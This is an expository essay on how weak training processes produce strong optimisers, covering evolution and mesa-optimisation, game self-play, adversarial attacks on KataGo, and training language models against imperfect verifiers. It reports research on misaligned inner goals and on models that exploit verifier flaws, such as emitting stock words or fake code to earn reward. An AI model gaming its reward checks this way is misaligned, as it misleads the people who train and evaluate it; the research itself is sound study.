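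Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is still evidence. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. All of the ten people would be in those rooms but only 1% of the thousand, so the probability of heads is 100/101. If you also accept the *self-indication assumption*, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times likelier before you consider your room number, which exactly cancels the evidence from the room number and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

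If we apply only the self-sampling assumption, and compare ourselves with other intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved is no evidence of how hard it was. If we add the self-indication assumption, easy evolution becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution before we consider any other evidence, and almost no evidence could overturn those odds. The same assumption makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if we start by giving that any nonzero probability. Someone who finds that hard to accept will want better evidence that selection is reliable.

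The history of life offers some evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. Abilities that evolved several times independently can't have been extremely hard to evolve, at least from the point where the lineages separated. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also developed considerable intelligence separately from us. But all these animals inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, and the evolution of nervous systems might have been the unlikely step. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth, although humans may have prevented it from evolving again by getting there first.

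The timing of our evolution also suggests how many improbable steps intelligence required. Suppose there were *n* hard steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the Earth remains habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time *t* is then proportional to tⁿ. Intelligence evolved about 4.5 billion years into a habitable period of roughly 5.6 billion. With seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets where intelligence evolves would have it this early, and with a hundred, fewer than one in a billion would. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them came after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But even one step can be arbitrarily improbable, so intelligence could still be common or almost unique.

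### The goals of what evolution made

Whether selection produced minds with the goals it selected for is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for this that are now common in AI safety. They call a process that searches for a good model, such as a training procedure, the *base optimiser*. If the model it finds is also an optimiser, which they define strictly as a system that searches internally, they call it a *mesa-optimiser*, with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta". The *base objective* is the criterion for choosing among models, and the *mesa-objective* is the criterion the chosen model uses to choose its actions. Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that did well on the training examples.

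In this analogy, natural selection is the base optimiser and its objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in spreading its genes, including through its relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out routines that selection has already tested. Humans also search for ways to get what they want, which is how they came to build computers. Most people don't want to maximise the number of copies of their genes. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

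Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely more heavily on the comparison with evolution. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training an AI to behave well won't give it the goals its makers intended, just as selection for reproduction gave people a taste for sugar and sex, not a desire for descendants. For most of human history the difference hardly showed, because people who pursued food and sex generally left children, but it became obvious once people were capable enough to invent artificial sweeteners and contraception. Soares expects something similar in AI. In what he calls a "sharp left turn", a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new situations, but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. *The Problem* (2025), a statement of the institute's case, adds that AI is unlikely to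 stall at human level, partly because giving an AI more hardware is easier than widening the human birth canal to fit a bigger brain.

Defenders of the analogy between natural selection and AI training admit that the two differ in many ways. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist replies that evolution is "our only example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence", and that the differences don't affect the lesson.

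*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that human abilities shot up because people became able to pass on what they had learned, which let knowledge accumulate. Before then, animals learned a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it was lost when they died, and selection only slightly changed the genes of the next generation. In Pope's view, AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, because it changes the model directly and keeps the changes. To repeat what happened to humans, he argues, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

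The information rates support part of this. Selection acted on genomes, which set up the brain's learning rules and basic drives, and its only feedback was how many descendants an organism left. It couldn't correct a child's desires as they formed, and it couldn't have favoured people who cared about their genes before anyone had the concept of a gene. An AI developer can correct a model many times a second during training, and a model trained on human writing has been exposed to the concepts its developers care about. But more feedback helps only in the situations where the developer gives it. In the maze where every door is red, more corrections would not distinguish an agent that wants doors from one that wants red things.

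Some critics dispute Pope's history, because animals passed things on without genes long before humans existed. Parents taught their young, mothers handed down useful microbes, and beavers left dams to their offspring. If escaping the genetic bottleneck was so valuable and common, it's unclear why only humans made a sudden jump, and why they made it when they did. Others object that explaining one sudden jump doesn't make it irrelevant to the next. Pope replies that cases with similar outcomes can have quite different causes, and that one is then no guide to the other.

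Another response is that nothing went wrong. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that the proper measure is how many copies of human genes exist, and that by this measure humans are an enormous success. The human population has grown from fewer than ten million before farming to more than eight billion now. A participant in the online discussion *Are humans misaligned with evolution* complains that people use "inclusive fitness" for two different ideas, one about individuals and one about genes. The population growth does show that minds with different goals can serve the original objective very well for a long time, but not that they share it. In many rich countries, people now have too few children to replace themselves.

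Since the book came out, critics have complained that its analogy is an extended metaphor with no falsifiable predictions. In March 2026, Liron Shapira, who shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, republished a 2023 debate with Pope. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!* he writes that Pope's understanding of machine learning forced him to update his position. Meanwhile, AI systems have changed in a way that may favour the analogy. Many now reason at length before they answer, trying approaches and dropping those that fail, while training may reward only the result. That looks more like an outer process shaping an inner one that does its own searching. But developers can often read the reasoning, stop it and train on it, which natural selection could not do.

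The analogy is good evidence that strong selection for one thing can produce a capable mind that wants something else. It is much weaker evidence about how often this will happen in AI training, because we can't estimate a frequency from one case and evolution differs from AI training in the ways Pope describes. It is no evidence that a weaker overseer must fail, since natural selection produced human minds without overseeing them.

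## Self-play: stronger players from the rules alone

The example of evolution doesn't settle how reliably a weak process can make a strong optimiser. Self-play, which trains a player on games against copies of itself, is easier to study because researchers can repeat the training, measure the player at every stage and list everything they gave it at the start.

### Checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was an early success. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who programmed it after only eight to ten hours of playing time. The program looked a few moves ahead, assumed its opponent would make the replies worst for the program, and scored the positions it could reach using a weighted sum of their features. Samuel supplied a list of features that might matter, but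 not their weights or whether each one helped or hurt.

To learn the weights, the program needed better scores to aim for, but its only scores came from the formula Samuel was trying to improve. He used look-ahead to get them, because even a crude score is more trustworthy a few moves later, when it is clear whether a threatened piece has escaped. The program compared its immediate score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer together. For self-play, Samuel used two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during games while Beta's stayed fixed, and Beta received Alpha's weights when Alpha proved stronger. After 28 games the program was a better-than-average player, though decent amateurs could still beat it.

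The programmer still set the goal. Samuel fixed in advance that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that if the program instead counted having fewer pieces as good, it would get better and better at give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a more impressive case in backgammon. A neural network estimated the likely result of a game from the position on the board, and the program chose the move that led to the best estimate. After each move, the program adjusted the network to bring earlier estimates closer to the latest one, and at the end of the game, closer to the actual result. It played randomly at first, and its first games sometimes lasted thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, a version that started with no knowledge of strategy was about as good as Tesauro's previous program,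 which had learned from recorded expert games.

Tesauro then added some features he had designed by hand for the previous program. The improved TD-Gammon lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten best players in the world, wrote that its positional judgement was "far better than mine". The program also changed how people play certain opening rolls. For thirty years, nearly all experts had left a piece exposed on these rolls in the hope of gaining a strong position. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a safer move, which soon almost completely replaced the old one in tournaments.

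Tesauro thought the dice had helped, because they forced the program to play a wide variety of positions. He warned that in a game without dice, a program might explore only a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that happened to work when it played itself.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Go has no dice. Two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture groups by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop with four steps:

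1. A neural network looks at the position and produces a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
2. A tree search explores 1,600 possible continuations. At each point it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average estimate from earlier explorations of that move, and U is a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where N is how often the search has already tried it. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages for all the moves that led there.
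3. The program plays one of the moves that the search explored most, and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the search's preferences and its estimates match the results. The loop then starts again with the new network.

In the last step, training reduces this quantity, averaged over many positions:

(z − v)² − Σ mₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

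Here *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, so the first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. In the second term, mₐ is the share of the search's explorations that began with move *a*. This term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal these shares. The last term penalises large values of the network's parameters, θ, and *c* sets how strongly.

The first run took three days and 4.9 million games. The resulting program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, using 4 specialised chips to its opponent's 48. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. The program from that run won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had used human games in its training and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

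Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting from random play.

### Why search improves on the network

Even after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network was much weaker without search. Silver and colleagues gave it an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of the time. Taken literally, the gap here means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

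Search helps because a judgement made later in the game is often more accurate, as Samuel had noticed. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Both choose at random. With four stones left, a player who takes one wins 75% of the time, while a player who takes two wins 50%. Although neither player has a strategy, anyone who plays out enough of these random games will find that taking one is better. Taking one is also the perfect move, because a player who faces three stones always loses to correct play.

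The *policy improvement theorem* makes this general. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each position. Let V(π, s) be the average result for a player who follows π from position *s*, and let Q(π, s, a) be the average result of making move *a* first and following π afterwards. A new policy π′ makes move *a* in position *s* with probability π′(a|s). The theorem is:

if Σ π′(a|s) · Q(π, s, a) ≥ V(π, s) for every *s*, then V(π′, s) ≥ V(π, s) for every *s*

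The sum runs over the available moves. In words, if using the new policy for just one move never makes the average result worse, then using it for every move never does either. This is because a player who uses the new policy for one move and then returns to the old one can't do worse on average by also using it for the second move, then the third, and so on until the game ends. In the game with four stones, random play wins 62.5% of the time. Improving only the first move raises this to 75%, and improving every move raises it to 100%.

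AlphaGo Zero satisfies the theorem's conditions only approximately. The theorem uses exact averages, but the search relies on the network's imperfect estimates, and the network learns to match the search only roughly. DeepMind therefore tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far. The new network had to win more than 55% of these games before DeepMind used it to generate training games. The theorem also assumes that the opponent's policy stays the same, so it can show that a new player does better against the old one, but not against every other opponent.

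The loop uses search to make a player stronger but slower, then distillation to make the stronger player fast. Iterated amplification, a proposal for overseeing AI, copies this pattern.

### What the designers supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built into the program. It had the exact rules, including which moves are legal, how each move changes the board and how to score a finished game. The network's design suited a square grid, and training used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. DeepMind also supplied the learning method, a great deal of computing power and a type of network that had worked well for recognising images.

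AlphaGo Zero's designers needed skill in machine learning, but they didn't need to be good at Go. The scoring rule replaced their judgement of the game. It identified the winner of each finished game without error, so they didn't have to tell good moves from bad ones, as a human teacher would. The other rules made it possible to simulate games, which replaced experience. Someone who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many as AlphaGo Zero did in three days.

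AlphaGo Zero's first teacher was a random player combined with a search and a scoring rule. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the program learned from "the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo itself", which describes the end of training better than the beginning. The search gave the network a target for every move, which provided much more to learn from than wins and losses alone. AlphaZero, the chess program that prompted Finzi and colleagues' puzzle, later learned in the same way.

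Few real tasks have a simulator and a perfect judge. Tesauro pointed out that a program learning to trade in financial markets might have only a fixed amount of historical data, while a backgammon program can generate as many games as it needs. A model learning to write thirty-year pension plans would have neither a simulator nor a perfect judge.

### Beating superhuman programs with bad Go

Self-play has repeatedly produced superhuman Go programs. ELF OpenGo, which learned much as AlphaGo Zero did, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and another program, KataGo, later beat ELF OpenGo. Self-play therefore reliably produces strong Go players, though they don't perform reliably against every opponent.

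Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could find out how KataGo's network would evaluate any position, but it couldn't see the network's parameters. The attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured whole. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

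The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo's search used 4,096 steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Yet the attacker is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

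Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. Self-play can improve a player against its current opponent without correcting a weakness that both share.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original attacker almost stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then examined three kinds of defence:

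- **More training on such positions.** A version of KataGo from May 2024 still lost 56% of games to a new form of the attack, even with 65,536 search steps per move.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defender could beat all the earlier attackers. But the final attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 steps. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096.
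- **A different type of neural network.** The new program lost 78% of games at 65,536 steps to an attacker adapted to it.

The defences increased the compute needed for attacks, and more search was sometimes enough to defeat the attacks. Defending against a known attack took fairly little compute. But training against one version of the ring attack didn't protect the program from other versions, although people find them all about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because changing the type of network didn't remove it. They suggest training against a more varied set of opponents and finding ways to discover attacks with less compute.

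The scoring rule identified the winner correctly every time, but KataGo could only learn from it about the kinds of positions that came up in training, and self-play evidently didn't produce enough of the dangerous ones. A system can therefore be unreliable even when its games are judged perfectly and its average play is superhuman. People had used KataGo to practise and analyse games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

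The attacks are also somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to oversee a stronger system, because a program that loses to amateurs exposed a serious flaw in one that beats professionals. People could understand the flaw and demonstrate it themselves, although removing it proved much harder than finding it.

### Language models that set their own problems

In Go, self-play automatically provides an opponent of the right strength, and the rules determine who has won. A language model that trains on its own problems needs something to replace both.

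*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which one language model both sets and solves programming problems. The model writes a short program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The computer rejects programs that won't run, are unsafe or don't always give the same output. Depending on the problem, the model then has to find the output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits several examples. Suppose a program adds up the digits of a number and squares the total. If the problem is to find an input that gives 144, the model might answer 57, and running the program would confirm the answer.

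In *Absolute Zero*, the computer checks the answers, so the model doesn't have to be a good judge of its own work. But "from the rules alone" fits this system less well than it fits AlphaGo Zero, which began with random parameters, because *Absolute Zero* begins with a language model that has already learned a great deal from text.

Setting useful problems is harder than checking the answers. If the model solves a problem on every attempt, or fails on every attempt, the scores are all the same and training can't use them to favour one attempt over another. In Go, a player and its copy are equally strong, so the result is usually uncertain. A model that sets problems needs another incentive to choose a suitable difficulty. Rewarding it for difficulty alone may produce material that the learner memorises without learning anything general, as Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Epiplexity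 Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Checking answers by running code doesn't entirely prevent this, because a program full of arbitrary arithmetic can be difficult and easy to check but teach very little.

Language models can also play ordinary games against themselves. Su and colleagues cite work in which this improved a model's results on reasoning tests by 10%, without human training data. They also cite an argument that self-improvement lasts only as long as the model keeps generating data with more structure to learn. On this view, gains stop when the new problems repeat what the model already knows or are too random to learn from, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

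Su and colleagues tried to reward useful material directly. One model generated text, a second model trained on it, and the first earned a reward when the second became better at predicting the text it had already trained on. The second model did better on language tests than one trained on text from a generator that never changed. This method needs no outside judge, but it rewards learnable text whether or not it is true, so a consistent set of false statements could earn a high reward.

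When no rule can check the answers, a model can judge them instead. R-Zero, a system from 2025, uses one copy of a model to write questions and another to answer each of them many times, and treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the model answers it eleven times. The majority will be right about 75% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 25% of the time if each attempt has a 40% chance. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and does harm on those it usually gets wrong, which become more common as the questions get harder.

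Training can often work despite random mistakes by the judge, but when a model's own answers are judged by majority vote, the mistakes are systematic. Each time a wrong answer wins, training makes the model more likely to give it, so it is even more likely to win the next vote. The model can become more confident in its mistakes this way, whereas the rules of Go stay the same as the players learn.

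## Bootstrapped training: learning from one's own checked answers

Bootstrapped training, like training on majority votes, has a model learn from its own answers, but a verifier first determines which answers are rewarded. A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output, such as comparing an answer with an answer key or running tests on a program. It supplies information about which answers are good, as the results of games did for Ashby's chess machine.

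### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Language models often answer more accurately if they write out their reasoning first, but paying people to write thousands of worked solutions is expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write its own. They started with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, thousands of questions with known answers, and a few worked examples. Their method repeats four steps:

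1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question.
2. A program discards every solution with a wrong final answer.
3. For the questions it got wrong, the model sees the right answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
4. The original model trains on all the solutions that reached the right answer, with the hints removed. The resulting model starts the next round.

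Even with worked examples to imitate, GPT-J at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right. After 16 rounds of training on its own checked answers, it got 89.5% right on numbers of up to five digits. On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where a shopper puts grapes before checking out, it scored 72.5%. A model 30 times larger, trained on the same questions, scored 73.0%.

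The program in step 2 checks the answer but not the reasoning. A random guess among five choices is right 20% of the time, so some answers with bad reasoning pass the check. Zelikman and colleagues found that without the hints in step 3, the model stopped improving once it could solve no new questions.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used the same idea on a much larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without human examples of reasoning. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program compared mathematical answers with a key and ran code against tests, and there was a further reward for using the required format. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

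Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 16 answers to the same question. If the reward counts only correctness and four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect.

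After 10,400 steps and more than five million answers, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer because it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although the reward depended only on the result and the format. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same argument, which the reward did not penalise. DeepSeek did not use a trained model to judge answers to reasoning problems, because it had found that a model trained for a long time against such a judge tends to exploit the judge's flaws.

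Most open reasoning models now rely on this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi's (2026) review of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*. Developers are extending it to medicine, science and writing, where the verifier is often another language model. Even in mathematics, verifiers make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. On the same test, a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

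### How accurate the verifier has to be

A verifier can be useful even if most of the answers it accepts are wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 80 right ones and 270 wrong ones, so 23% of the accepted answers are right. If training makes the model reproduce the accepted mixture exactly, the next round starts from 23%. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.8/0.3, so the share of right answers rises to 44%, 68% and 85% over the next three rounds.

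This works because the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, measure the difference:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. The rule-based checker that Gupta and Joshi cite has a J of 0.90, and the language model has a J of 0.50.

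Rad and colleagues then worked out how the share of wrong answers to a question, *p*, changes under the kind of training DeepSeek used. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, they found that

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J appears because right answers earn J more reward than wrong ones on average, and σ appears because the advantage formula divides by it. Everything on the right except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer when J is above 0 and eventually dominate when it is below 0. Rad and colleagues compare this to natural selection.

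The equation also implies that a model learns fastest from questions of medium difficulty. With a perfect verifier, the model improves more than a hundred times faster on a question it gets right half the time than on one it gets right 1% of the time.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. After training, it solved 20.8% with a J of 1, 18.6% with a J of 0.7, 13.4% with a J of 0 and 0.2% with a J of −0.1.

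The theory also predicts that training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy, and that errors only slow it down. The experiment was too short to confirm this, since the runs with errors were still behind when it ended. The type of error also mattered, not just J. With a J of 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were correct programs being rejected, but 14.6% when they were all wrong programs being accepted.

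Other experiments also suggest that training tolerates many random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed all the test results for a random share of programming questions, choosing afresh each time a question came up. Their main model scored 89.0% without errors. It scored within one point of that when they reversed the results for 20% of questions and within about two points at 30%, but did much worse at 40%. These figures are uncertain because the test had only 90 problems. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

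Reversing every verdict on a question exactly reverses the advantages of its answers. If this happens 20% of the time, the average training update still points in the right direction, at 60% of its normal strength. Errors that affect individual answers distort the comparison between them, and in a small number of runs they seemed to do more damage.

Models differ in how much error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a Qwen model trained with 40% of questions reversed scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when trained without errors. A Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30%, even though J was still 0.4.

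### Errors that repeat

Random verifier errors do limited harm because they partly cancel out. A verifier that wrongly accepts an answer once may reject it the next time. A systematic error happens every time the same kind of answer comes up, so training keeps rewarding the same mistake.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that the verifier always accepts one particular wrong answer, which the model gives 5% of the time at first. The verifier still accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of the other wrong ones. The shares then change as follows, with J calculated afresh from the model's answers after each round:

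| Round | Right answers | Wrong answer that always passes | Other wrong answers | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 21% | 13% | 66% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 34% | 26% | 40% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 41% | 40% | 18% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 42% | 51% | 7% | −0.12 |
| 5 | 39% | 59% | 2% | −0.17 |

The wrong answer overtakes the right one in the fourth round, and the model gets worse after that. A test of the verifier before training would have given a comfortable J of 0.46. But J depends on which wrong answers the model gives, and selection removes the ones the verifier catches, leaving those it misses. The equation of Rad and colleagues still gives the right direction at each moment, but it can't predict the final result from the starting J alone. They note that the verifier's error rates may drift during training.

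The favoured wrong answer overtakes the right one here only because the verifier sometimes rejects the right one. If the verifier accepted every right answer, both would grow at the same rate, so right answers would stay twice as common and level off at two-thirds of the total.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, observed both kinds of failure. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, adding one flaw at a time to a perfect verifier. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word but still mostly reasoned correctly. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write something resembling Python code, followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi put the final accuracy at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with the perfect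 verifier.

The difference arose because answers that opened with "Certainly" tended to contain good reasoning, while answers with code tended to be wrong. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases and found that the outcome depended mainly on how common a phrase was initially and whether it tended to appear in right or wrong answers. Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers usually disappeared before they could do any harm.

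A verifier that makes fewer errors can still produce worse training results. When the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, accuracy levelled off. When it accepted errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to err in that direction.

Rejecting good answers did much less damage, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model switched to Chinese, and an OLMo model got past the language detector by repeating English words. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

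Egashira and colleagues also tried using the perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten was mostly enough in cases where accuracy would otherwise have levelled off, but they needed it for every second step where accuracy would have collapsed. Occasional checks by a better judge can help a lot, but how often they are needed depends on the imperfect verifier's flaw.

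Flaws that researchers add on purpose may be worse than those that occur naturally. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a widely used collection of programming tasks with about three tests each, which some wrong programs pass every time. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance, then trained one set of models with these tests and another with about a hundred stricter tests per task. In the main model, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Yet the models trained with the weaker tests scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks, and Zhang could rule out a loss of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

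This is partly because correct programs nearly always pass the weaker tests too, so a buggy program that passes gets no more reward than a correct one. The models already wrote the same kinds of buggy programs before training, and training didn't increase these programs' share of the rewarded ones, even in runs twice as long. It probably also helped that a bug that gets past the tests for one task usually doesn't help on another, whereas "python" worked on every problem.

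Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models trained for longer might still find tricks that work everywhere. Language-model judges seem more vulnerable to such tricks. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the judge tended to approve stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In single runs by Plesner and colleagues, replacing the tests with a 30-billion-parameter judge lowered the best score from 90.0% to 87.1%, and a 4-billion-parameter judge lowered it to 70.4%.

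### Training on unchecked answers

If nothing checks the answers, right and wrong ones are equally likely to enter the next round of training, so J is 0. Models can still get worse by chance. Suppose 1% of a model's texts mention some rare subject, and the next model trains on 100 of the first model's texts, picked at random. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the subject. If the next model then never mentions it either, later models that train only on each other's texts can't recover it.

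Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described this process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a series of language models, each on text written by the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced more and more nonsense. The ninth model continued a passage about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

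Training on AI-generated text need not end in collapse, although people often took this result to mean that it always would. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added each generation's new text to it, instead of replacing the old data. They proved that, in a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data are replaced, but is at most π²/6 (about 1.6) times its first-generation value if the data accumulate. Their experiments with language models also showed no collapse when data accumulated.

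Keeping the original data protects what the model has already learned, but the data processing inequality implies that the model's own text can't add information about the world. Checking that text with a verifier such as an answer key can add information, because the results depend on something besides the model.

### Whether the training creates new ability

Even a perfect verifier can only select from the answers a model produces. Many researchers therefore suspect that this kind of training only makes models better at finding answers they could already give.

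*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for this. It uses *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. With one attempt, trained models did better than their base models, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. During one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

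Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of them. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, distilling a stronger model's reasoning into the base model let it solve more problems.

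On this account, bootstrapped training resembles one iteration of AlphaGo Zero's loop. A base model with 256 attempts and a verifier solves problems well but slowly, and training produces a model that does nearly as well in far fewer attempts. AlphaGo Zero could repeat its loop many times, but a language model may not be able to if training makes its answers less varied. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts this loss of variety, because the most common way of solving a problem tends to displace other ways that also work.

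Other research has found signs of new ability. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training, reported lasting gains beyond the base model on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, but not on others. More training isn't enough by itself, though. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run in which the model suddenly got worse at programming when the researchers continued training without changes. Their training penalised the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself, and progress resumed after they replaced that copy with a newer one and reset the training algorithm.

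A fall in pass@256 may also hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall to excessive training on problems that the model can already solve. The researchers found that a trained model could solve some of the problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Luck could account for part of this. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem per attempt fails 256 times in a row 60% of the time, and has a 40% chance of succeeding in another 256 attempts without any training. The researchers also limited training to problems with no successes in eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to explain by luck.

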